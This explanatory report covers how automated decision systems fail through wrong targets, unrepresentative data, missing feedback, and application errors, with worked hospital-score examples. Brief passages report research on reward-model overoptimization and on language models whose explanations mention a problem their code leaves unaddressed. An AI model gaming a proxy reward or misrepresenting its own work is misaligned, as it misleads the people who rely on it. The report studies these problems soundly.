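# How deployed decision systems fail: wrong specifications, unrepresentative data, missing feedback and application errors

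## How an automated decision system is built, and four ways it can miss its goal

An automated decision system is software that decides a case, or gives a person a score or recommendation to use in deciding it. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, courts to estimate whether a defendant will appear for trial, banks to approve loans, and schools to find pupils who may drop out. Some systems consist of a few rules that officials wrote. Others are statistical models that engineers fitted to old records, and newer ones run on language models, which take in and produce text.

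Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, call the evidence that automated decision systems improve social outcomes "slim or inconsistent at best". They trace much of the problem to the steps between a prediction and its result. Someone has to turn a number into a category and the category into an action, and then the action has to work.

In this report, a system fails when it does not achieve the goal its owner gave for installing it, even if it runs for years without an error message. Sabotage, such as forging records or crafting inputs to trick the software, does not count. Unfair treatment of a group counts when it results from one of the four failures defined below, for instance when a model works worse for patients who rarely appeared in its training records.

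Having a bad goal is different from missing a goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates this with a care programme whose software predicted patients' health costs and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from joining. On the usual account, the developers used cost to stand in for need and overlooked that equally ill Black patients cost less. But if the health system wanted only to cut spending, the software met its goal, and the objection is to the goal itself.

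The four failures are these:

- *Specification mismatch*: the system does what its makers told it to do, but what they told it differs from the goal. A hospital wants to prevent avoidable returns, and its score ranks patients by the chance of any return, planned chemotherapy stays included.
- *Distribution shift*: the cases a system meets in use differ statistically from those its makers trained or tested it on. A score fitted to patients of a city teaching hospital misjudges patients of a rural one, who live two hours from a clinic.
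- *Missing feedback*: the results of decisions go unobserved, arrive too late, or never reach anyone who could correct the system. Patients who fall ill again go to a different hospital, and the first one counts them as successes.
- *Application error*: either an implementation error, meaning faulty code, data handling or integration, or a context error, meaning use for a purpose, place or workflow that the system does not fit. It is an implementation error if a laboratory feed changes units and every kidney result enters the score ten times too high, and a context error if managers start using a score for home visits to decide who can leave hospital early.

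### A hospital score, from goal to test

A hypothetical hospital wants fewer patients to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a national estimate that about 13.3% of discharged patients in the United States are readmitted in that time. The hospital's nurses can make 240 home visits for every 1,000 discharges, and its managers want a score to decide which patients get one.

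The goal is to prevent the returns that a visit can prevent, but no column in the hospital's records measures these. The quantity the decision-maker cares about is called the construct, and the recorded quantity that the system predicts in its place is called the target. Here the team chooses "any inpatient stay within 30 days" as the target, mostly because the billing records already contain it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn against attributing such choices to naivety. Hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so modellers find billing quantities in the records.

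Specification mismatch enters at this point, and the planned chemotherapy stays are its milder form. A deeper gap separates risk from benefit. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without a visit and Y(1) the outcome with one, where 1 means a return and 0 means none, and let X be everything on file about the patient. With E for the expected value and t for a cut-off, the hospital could follow either of two rules:

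Visit if E[Y(0) | X] > t (highest risk first)

Visit if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t (largest benefit first)

Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of returning to hospital without a visit and 58% with one, while another has a 30% chance without a visit and 15% with one. The risk rule sends the nurse to the first patient, whose chance of returning falls by only 2 percentage points, rather than to the second, whose chance would fall by 15. Raji and colleagues set out both rules (with the sign reversed, for outcomes where more is better) and give a case in which prediction alone is enough: someone who knows that umbrellas work only needs to forecast rain. A hospital seldom knows that much about the effect of its visits. Choosing by risk is still defensible, because it protects the worst-off and risk is far easier to estimate than benefit. Raji and colleagues object that organisations tend to make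 this choice without noticing, by adopting a tool that somebody else designed.

A prediction can also cover a different period from the one that matters for the decision. In 617,841 discharges from the 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals, Alkayali and colleagues found that 68.2% of the returns within 30 days happened in the first 14. They built a separate model for each part of the month and picked the 5% of patients with the highest scores. Of the patients picked for the first week, 58.3% returned during that week, compared with 12.9% of those picked for days 22 to 30. A good 30-day score can therefore be of little use to a nurse deciding whom to see in week four.

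Next, the team gathers records of past discharges. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish the development population, on which engineers build and test a model, from the use population, on which the model is used after installation. The two may differ from the first day, or distribution shift may arise later as the town ages or treatments change. The same records can also lack feedback because they omit returns to other hospitals, a limitation that Alkayali and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. Past decisions also affect which outcomes can be observed. Statisticians use the term selective labels when outcomes exist only for cases that were decided one way, such as loans that a bank granted.

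An algorithm then trains the model by adjusting it until its scores fit the old outcomes, and the engineers test it on records they held back. This test can show that a model has merely memorised its training cases, but not whether it will work at another hospital, because the held-back records come from the same place as the training data. Checking that requires external validation, which means measuring accuracy at sites or on people not used to build the model. The drop in accuracy can be large. *Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay*, a study of elderly patients with type 2 diabetes, reports an AUROC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 0.77 for readmission on internal validation, and 0.63 and 0.67 on two external groups. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* includes a model whose AUROC ranged from 0.53,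 close to guessing, to 0.74 depending on the hospital.

### One table of 1,000 patients

Suppose the invented hospital tests its score on 1,000 past discharges from before the visits began, and flags the 240 patients who score above a threshold.

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

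The base rate, the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 60 of 240, or 25%, so three visits in four would go to people who were not coming back anyway. Overall accuracy is 78%, lower than the 90% that a score would achieve by flagging nobody.

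Calculating the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires the individual scores as well as the table. Pairing each of the 100 patients who returned with each of the 900 who did not gives 90,000 pairs. If the returning patient has the higher score in 67,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It can be calculated without choosing a threshold, which is convenient, but it doesn't show how well the system performs at the threshold it actually uses.

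The choice of threshold depends on staff and costs as much as on statistics. If the hospital raises it until only 100 patients qualify, and 40 of those are true cases, PPV rises to 40% while sensitivity falls to 40%. The Mayo Clinic model shows the same trade-off on real patients. At an AUROC of 0.796 and a base rate of 16.3%, Alkayali and colleagues report a PPV of 74.3% when the hospital selects the top 5% of patients, 57.2% for the top 10% and 43.1% for the top 20%. Those figures imply that the 5% cut-off finds roughly 23% of the patients who return, and the 20% cut-off about 53%.

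PPV also moves with the base rate, even when nothing about the score changes. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* gives the formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The invented score's PPV drops from 25% to about 14% on a ward where 5% of patients return, and rises to 43% where 20% return. When an outcome is rare, most warnings can be wrong even if the test is accurate. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 96%, a warning about something that happens to 2% of patients is right only about a third of the time. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it fails under distribution shift. In the diabetes study, specificity fell from 85% on internal validation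 to 68% in one of the external groups.

Papers disagree somewhat about which performance measure to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC, accepts sensitivity and specificity only as a pair, and calls PPV more practical than either. The paper on early warning scores rejects AUROC (which it calls the C-statistic) for its purpose, because most hospital warnings concern rare events. The two positions are closer than they look, since AUROC measures how well a model ranks people, while PPV is the share of alerts that are correct, which matters to the nurse who responds to them. *Analysis of Clinical Criteria for Discharge Among Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19* reports both measures, with an AUROC of 0.73 and a PPV of 14.6% for return or death at the chosen cut-off.

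None of these measures counts the returns prevented. If the 240 visits prevent one in five of the 60 returns among flagged patients, they prevent 12, or one for every 20 visits. Alkayali and colleagues also use the one-in-five figure in their calculations and label it hypothetical.

### Installation, use and monitoring

Installing the score means connecting it to live records, which can introduce implementation errors, such as a field that arrives empty, a code that changes or a list that refreshes a day late. Managers also decide who sees the score and what those people can do about it. Raji and colleagues treat this as a change of policy in its own right. Telling a nurse that a patient's risk is 80% helps only if she then does something differently.

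Staff then decide whether to use the score. If there are too many false alarms, they learn to dismiss the true ones too. People can also use a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Suresh and Guttag describe one such context error, in which judges have based the length of a sentence partly on tools that estimate the chance of a future crime.

Visits make these failures harder to detect through monitoring because they change the outcomes used to check the score. After the system is installed, if a flagged patient does not return to the hospital, the hospital cannot tell whether the flag was a false alarm or the visit worked. If it fills in the table of 1,000 patients again, every return that a visit prevented will look like an error by the score. If engineers later retrain the model on those records, it may learn to classify the patients whom visits helped as never having been at risk.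 Missing feedback can therefore do harm even when every outcome is recorded, because nobody observes what would have happened without the visit.

### Fixed rules, language models and failures that overlap

Learning from data is only one way to make such a system. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies rules people have written, models that imitate past human judgements, and models that predict a target, as the hospital score does. Participants quoted in the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) pointed out that errors arise when written rules are turned into code, because programmers have to settle ambiguous terms and no "code court" rules on whether they got the policy right. Rigid forms can also defeat a rule's purpose. The textbook chapter describes an assessor for a state caregiver programme who recorded that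 a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee.

A fixed rule can also fail after working for years. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009 and nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have triggered an alert for a year anyway, so the number of alerts showed no change at first and then fell gradually. One investigator found the fault by accident in February 2013 while demonstrating the software. The team estimated that about 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, though several can concern the same patient. This is called a silent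 failure, because the system keeps producing normal-looking output and no alarm goes off. Hospitals depend heavily on users to report faults, but users rarely report an alert they never saw. Of the 29 chief medical information officers the team surveyed, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports.

The amiodarone case began as an implementation error and lasted because of missing feedback. Such combinations are common, and sometimes the type of failure is itself open to dispute. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic alert that warned staff when a patient lacked the right isolation precautions. Staff overrides of the alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. A technical group found no errors in the alert's logic and no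 changes to it. One could call this distribution shift, because conditions on the wards had changed, or a context error, because the rule no longer suited the way people worked.

These four categories are a working division, and published schemes divide failures differently. Suresh and Guttag use six categories and say that any of them can combine. Categories are useful because different failures need different remedies. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, an engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and adding more photographs of women fixes the problem. Her colleague's model for rating job candidates underrates women, but adding more data on women doesn't help because the model is trained to predict the ratings that people gave in the past.

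Services and agents built on language models (an agent carries out a task in several steps, often using other software) go through similar stages, and Liu and colleagues extend their framework to generative AI. The goal becomes a written instruction and a marking scheme, the test becomes a set of sample tasks, and the threshold becomes a rule for when the agent hands over to a person. The marking scheme can contain a specification mismatch that is easy to miss. In *READY or Not* (2026), the main analysis counts an agent's run as a success if its verdict matches a reference verdict. But 21.9% of the 12,000 runs contained a disqualifying fault in how the agent had worked, and such a run could still end in the right verdict. Counting runs with such a fault as failures lowered the success rate by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system, and raised the average share of work that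 needed human review from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers who study the same tool often examine different parts of the decision process. Raji and colleagues show this for the risk scores that judges consult before trial. Some researchers compare scores with later arrests, some observe how volunteers in a laboratory respond to a score, some show judges the score in certain cases and withhold it in others, and some measure the effects of detention on people without considering the score. Raji and colleagues also note that New York City publishes a great deal about the accuracy of its pretrial tool but nothing about how judges' release decisions change with the score.

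| Kind of evidence | What one can learn from it | What stays hidden | Failures it reveals best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | What must follow if certain assumptions hold | Whether they hold in a given office or ward | Specification mismatch, distribution shift, missing feedback |
| Controlled experiment | The effect of one fault that researchers introduce on purpose | How often that fault occurs in ordinary use | Any that researchers can stage |
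| Accuracy check of a tool in use | How scores compare with recorded outcomes | Whether staff acted on them and anyone benefited | Distribution shift |
| Outcome trial | Whether results improve when people have the tool | Often, which link broke when they do not | Specification mismatch, context errors |
| Court case or official inquiry | Who knew what, and when, from documents and testimony | How typical the case is | Application errors, missing feedback |
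| Company's own record | The technical cause and the timeline | Whatever the company leaves out | Implementation errors |
| Public incident collection | The range of things that go wrong across many sectors | How common they are, since nobody counts the uninjured or the unaware | Failures that outsiders can notice |

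## What theory says about wrong targets and unrepresentative data

Theory can establish how a system must behave if its data meet certain conditions, even before anyone builds the system. The arguments about specification mismatch and distribution shift are fairly well worked out, and most need only averages and basic probability.

### Training on a stand-in for the goal

Many learning algorithms look for the scores with the smallest average squared error. Let X be everything on file about a person, Y the recorded target and f(X) the model's score. Among people with identical files, the average squared error splits into two parts:

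E[(f(X) − Y)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

When a score predicts a recorded target Y from a person's file X, its expected squared error has two parts. The first is the variance, Var(Y | X), which no model can reduce because people with the same file still have different outcomes. The second is the squared difference between the score and E[Y | X], the average recorded target among people with that file. A flexible enough model approaches this average as records accumulate, so the second part shrinks toward zero. But if the decision-maker cares about a different quantity, V, the model's predictions of V will still be off by E[Y | X] − E[V | X], and more records do not reduce that gap.

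Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra care to the people in greatest need, and uses past visits and treatments to measure need. How much care people use also depends on how easily they can get it:

recorded use = need × access

Access of 1.0 means a person gets all the care she needs, and 0.7 means she gets 70% of it. The clinic offers extra care to anyone with a predicted use of 8 or more. A person with access 1.0 qualifies at a need of 8, but a person with access 0.7 qualifies only at 8 / 0.7, or about 11.4. Even if the model predicts use perfectly, someone with access 0.7 and a need of 10 is turned away, while healthier people with full access qualify. The same problem arises in the care-programme software that predicted cost instead of need.

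Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors. Let β be the weights that best predict the true outcome. Suppose the proxy's error (proxy minus truth) depends on the predictors with weights α and on the true outcome with weight γ. Regression on the proxy then converges on

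(1 + γ)β + α

instead of β. Purely random error does no lasting harm, since α and γ are then zero. Error that follows a predictor, such as a patient's postcode, gets into the predictions and makes them systematically too high or too low for some postcodes.

Adding predictors can make a model trained on a proxy worse at predicting the true outcome, though extra predictors usually help. Say half the clinic's patients have access 1.0 and half have 0.7, test results reveal need exactly, and postcode reveals access. For patients with a need of 10, a model that uses postcode predicts a use of 10 for half and 7 for the rest, so its squared error against need averages (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5. Without postcode, it predicts 8.5 for all of them, and the squared error falls to 2.25. Everyone then qualifies at the same need, about 9.4. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives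 conditions under which leaving out predictors is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome. One such condition, described by Mikhaeil and colleagues, is that a predictor rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome (or the reverse) when the other predictors are held fixed.

Adding people to the training data can backfire too. A model trained only on the clinic's full-access patients would learn that use equals need, and if it were then applied to low-access patients, it would score them correctly from their test results. Adding low-access patients' records to the training data would teach it to score them too low. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports something similar in tests on several datasets: even when the bias in a disadvantaged group's labels was fairly weak, the group could do better if it was left out of the training set entirely. So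 the standard advice to collect more data on under-represented groups holds only if the labels mean the same thing for everyone.

If the clinic knew each patient's access, it could correct its score by dividing by access. But a recorded use of 7 is consistent with both a need of 7 with full access and a need of 10 with access 0.7, and the clinic cannot tell the two apart from billing records alone. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) argues more generally that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because the bias exists only in relation to what the decision-maker wants to know. The paper also distinguishes labels that record a different concept from labels that record the right concept with errors that vary between groups. Using recorded use in place of need is an example of the first, and a blood-oxygen sensor that is less accurate for some patients would be an example of the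 second.

When the data contain only a proxy for the true outcome, outside knowledge has to connect the two. Mikhaeil and colleagues treat the true outcome as a hidden quantity and state their assumptions about how the proxy arises from it. In their diabetes example, survey data show who has a diagnosis but not who has the disease. They assume that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and use public-health research to adjust for the difference. Where such knowledge is thin, they vary the assumption. This doesn't correct the predictions, but it shows the clinic how much they depend on a guess.

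A less demanding safeguard is to compare a score with several imperfect proxies for the intended target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes checks against a single proxy as brittle, because the result depends heavily on which proxy is used. It also compares the score with something the score should not predict, such as gender or a different outcome. A model can pass a check against one reasonable proxy and still mainly predict the variable it should not.

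### Selecting people by a noisy score

A proxy that is right on average still misleads people who select by it. Let the score be M = V + ε, where V is a person's true value, measured from the average, and ε is independent noise that averages zero. Suppose V and ε have the same distribution, and look only at people who score 10. Their value and noise must add up to 10, and since nothing distinguishes the two statistically, each averages 5. The expected value therefore rises by only half a point for each point of score:

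E[V | M] = M / 2

For unequal variances, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training language models, gives a more general formula. With averages set to zero it becomes

E[V | M] = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε))

which is exact for normal (bell-shaped) distributions. If everyone's score is equally noisy, the clinic should still pick the highest scorers, though they will turn out less needy than their scores suggest. The ranking itself goes wrong when some scores are noisier than others. Take a patient with a thin file and a score of 10, half of whose variance is noise, and one with a long file and a score of 8, a fifth of whose variance is noise. Their expected values are 5 and 6.4, so the patient with the lower score should come first.

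Nobody in these examples tried to raise a score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes this selection effect from three other effects that are also called Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Selection on noise is the "regressional" form, which occurs with any inexact measure. In the "extremal" form, the link between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in storms beyond its design limit. The "causal" form comes from changing the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades without changing how much students have learned. In the "adversarial" form, which includes gaming, other people respond to the measure for their own ends.

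Not every deliberate response is gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses the term only for responses that make decisions worse, by getting someone accepted whom the system would rightly have rejected. A woman corrects an error if she removes signs of her gender from a CV because a hiring model wrongly counts them against her. Keeping the formula secret may discourage gaming, but it would also prevent her correction, and it does not reduce selection on noise. A second assessment with independent errors does help with selection on noise, because it gives an unbiased estimate for the people the clinic picked using the first.

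The harm selection can do depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) first consider a goal with a maximum value and an error with no upper limit. Above a certain score, any further increase must come from error, so a stricter cut-off stops improving the average goal value of those selected. If extreme errors are even more common, following a power law, score and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They estimate that, with such errors, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. This minimum fraction is roughly half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The problem is far milder when errors are normally distributed.

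All of that assumes the error is unrelated to the goal, which fails in the clinic, where the shortfall in recorded use grows with need. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. At high cut-offs the expected goal rises with the score at the rate

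(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the rate is 0.8 when c is 0, about 0.71 when c is 1, and 1.0 when c is −1. The requirement that the goal vary more than the error rules out cases such as a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, where the rate is −0.25 and people with higher scores have less need on average. That could happen if the sickest people had by far the worst access to care.

Heavy-tailed errors can do more harm when they depend on the goal than when they are independent of it. In one constructed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and the average goal value among those selected falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises. It falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. These results describe the limit of ever-stricter selection, which a clinic that takes a quarter of its patients may never get near.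 They matter more for a system that searches thousands of options and keeps one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in that setting, where true reward sometimes fell as the proxy reward rose. Independent noise of the simple kind cannot have been the only problem, because true reward would then always have risen with the proxy.

### Predicting an outcome when the decision needs an effect

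The two rules for home visits showed that an accurate score can still lead to visits for people who gain little from them. The table gives invented chances of returning to hospital for four patients and adds how often nurses visited similar patients in the past.

| Patient | Return without a visit | Return with a visit | Reduction | Similar patients visited in the past | Return rate in the records |
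|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | none | 80% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | none | 60% |
| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points | 90% | 17.5% |
| D | 20% | 5% | 15 points | none | 20% |

A hospital that can give two visits prevents 0.12 returns on average if it chooses the patients at highest risk, A and B, and 0.40 if it chooses the patients who would benefit most, C and D.

The last column shows the effect of the retraining problem described earlier. In the records, 90% of patients like C received a visit, which lowers their risk from 40% to 15%, so their recorded rate is 10% × 40% + 90% × 15% = 17.5%. A model trained on these records ranks C last, although C has the third-highest risk without a visit and the most to gain from one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and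 colleagues, 2023) describes a real hospital model in which the same mechanism made asthma appear to protect against readmission, because doctors had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

To recover the risk without a visit, which is the average of Y(0) in the earlier notation, the hospital can train only on patients who had none:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, no visit]

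Alternatively, it can weight each unvisited patient by one over the share of similar patients who went unvisited, which gives patients like C a weight of 10. Both methods require overlap, meaning that some patients of every kind went unvisited. They also assume that the files contain everything that influenced both the nurses' choices and the outcomes. If nurses visited people who looked frail and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong. The risk with a visit is even harder to estimate because the records contain no visited patients like A, B or D. The hospital would have to run a trial or use evidence from elsewhere.

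Language models that write analysis code often fail to distinguish recorded risk from risk without an intervention. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child-welfare, healthcare and employment decisions. Without a hint in the request, none of the six models they tried in August 2026 handled this distinction properly in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, success reached 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the issue but the code did not address it. A human reviewer may not catch this. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure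 that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Whether risk is a good guide to benefit depends on the programme. Liu and colleagues discuss an American scheme that scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on them, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. The prediction model improved on earlier ones, but predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, a problem that a better forecast could not have fixed.

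Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that many decisions need no estimate of effects at all. Their argument separates two ways in which an action a can change a payoff π that also depends on an outcome Y:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct benefit of acting. Its size depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The remaining term contains ∂Y/∂a, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. In the umbrella case, ∂Y/∂a is zero because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. A rain dance is worth doing only if it causes rain, and a forecast cannot show whether it does.

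Kleinberg and colleagues' practical case is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year benefits little. Using data on 65,395 patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, they trained a model to predict death between one and 12 months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4.2% of all patients died in that period. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the share was 43.5% in their table but 56% in their text. They calculate that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to healthier eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. They also checked for signs that the riskiest patients might have had more to gain, such as previous visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference.

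Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions resemble the umbrella example. They collected 47 applications of prediction to decisions about individuals and found none in which one could identify the best action without a causal model. Some decisions change the outcome itself, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely. In other cases, people at equal risk respond differently to the same intervention. For example, a student may be at high risk of dropping out because he is about to move to another city, and tutoring will not keep him. Wang and colleagues also object to the surgery example because it assumes that everyone who survives benefits equally and gives patients no say in how to value a chance of relief. The plan would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. They concede that their objection is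 weaker if the plan covers only the riskiest 1%.

Both sides have a point, and much of the dispute goes away when the question is about a particular decision. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a forecast of how long someone will be unemployed may be all he needs to decide how much to save. An agency can't use the same forecast to determine whether a training course will get him a job. According to Liu and colleagues, prediction is enough only if there is an action that helps everyone, whatever their circumstances. Large cash payments to people on the verge of homelessness might be such an action, but often nobody has checked whether one exists. When the decision affects the outcome, even accuracy is weak reassurance. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, deaths among those patients will seem to confirm the model. This is one way a forecast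 can become the kind of prophecy that *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Suppose now that the target is right and the trouble is distribution shift. Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting a person with file x and outcome y. One can write it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Three kinds of shift follow, depending on which piece changes:

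- *Covariate shift*: the mix of files P(x) changes, while people with the same file keep the same chance of the outcome. A town ages, but a 75-year-old with a given history is as likely to return to hospital as before.
- *Label shift*: the base rate P(y) changes, while people with a given outcome keep the same range of files. There is more flu this month, but flu looks the same.
- *Concept shift*: the chance of the outcome for a given file, P(y | x), changes. A new drug halves the risk of patients whose records look no different.

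Real shifts often combine more than one type. A change in what people do about a risk can also cause concept shift. If the hospital in the four-patient table stops its visits, the return rate for patients like C rises from 17.5% to 40%, even though nothing in their files has changed. A model of the risk without a visit would still be right, which is one reason Liu and colleagues prefer such models when past interventions may not continue.

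Covariate shift does no harm to a model that has learned the correct chance for every kind of file. Few models have. They tend to fit best where the training records are plentiful, and the new cases may lie elsewhere. Reweighting deals with this by counting each old record in proportion to how common its kind is in the new place:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 90% of a hospital's original patients are under 65, and its model is wrong about 5% of the patients under 65 and 20% of those 65 or over, for an overall error of 6.5%. To estimate the error in a new town where 60% of patients are 65 or over, the hospital gives each older patient's record a weight of 6 and each younger patient's record a weight of 0.44. The expected error is then 14%. The hospital can calculate this before it has any outcomes from the new town, and it can use the same weights to retrain the model.

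Reweighting makes estimates less precise. With those weights, 1,000 old records give about as much precision as 265 equally weighted ones, because a hundred older patients now stand for most of the town. If the old hospital had no older patients, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. This would violate the overlap condition, and no algorithm can get around that without an assumption about the people missing from the data. Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of accident risk. The state now has to decide whether people under 16 may drive, but its records contain no drivers that young. Reweighting also doesn't correct a wrong target, because reweighted records of use still measure only use.

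Label shift changes what an alarm means. Take a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and 1,000 people.

| Base rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16 / 114 = 14% |

When the base rate drops like this, individual risk estimates need to drop too. A patient with an estimated risk of 50% at the old site would have a risk of about 7.5% at the new one. A tenfold drop is realistic: Wang and colleagues cite a pretrial tool used in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data. Sensitivity and specificity are guaranteed to stay fixed only under pure label shift, so the drop in specificity in the diabetes study suggests that something else also changed.

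Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general result in 2010, for models that give yes-or-no answers. Let h be a model from some family H, let ε_S(h) be its error rate at the old site (the source) and ε_T(h) its error rate at the new one (the target site). Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error at the new site is at most the error at the old site, plus a measure of how much the two populations differ, plus λ, the smallest combined error, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), that any one model in the family achieves across the two sites. The middle term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest difference between the sites, over all pairs of models in the family, in how often the two models disagree. Calculating it requires only files, not outcomes. Such disagreement matters in practice because training can produce several models that fit the old records equally well but diverge on new ones, a problem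 called underspecification.

If the old error is 6%, the disagreement term 10% and λ 4%, the error at the new site cannot exceed 20%. This upper bound is often loose, so the actual error may be far lower. Nobody can calculate λ without outcomes from the new site. If two hospitals had patients with identical files but every outcome was reversed, a model that was perfect at one would always be wrong at the other. The disagreement term would be zero, and λ would account for the entire increase in error.

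### What the inputs alone can reveal

Outcomes often take months or years to arrive, so it matters which shifts in the data a hospital can detect from files and scores alone.

| Shift | Detectable without new outcomes? | Correctable without new outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes, by comparing old and new files | Yes, by reweighting, if the populations overlap and the chance of the outcome for each file has stayed the same |
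| Label | Usually, because a different base rate changes the mix of files and scores | Yes, if files for each outcome look the same as before and the score separates the outcomes |
| Concept | Not in general, since the files may not change at all | No |

For label shift the correction is short. The share of people whom the test flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

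At the new site in the example, the test flags 11.4% of people. Solving for the base rate gives (0.114 − 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 2%, without diagnosing anyone. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity had fallen unnoticed from 0.90 to 0.89, the test would flag 12.4% of people and the same calculation would give 3.4%.

The files do not show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the test normally flags 24% of people at a base rate of 20%, and one month it flags 31%. If this is label shift, the base rate has risen to 30%. If it is covariate shift, and flagged and unflagged people each have the same risk as before, the base rate is only about 24%. A hospital planning beds would want to know which is right. It needs either a reason to believe one explanation, such as a known flu outbreak, or some actual outcomes, and even a modest random sample of those would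 help. Detecting concept shift reliably requires outcomes, because it is a change in the relationship between files and outcomes.

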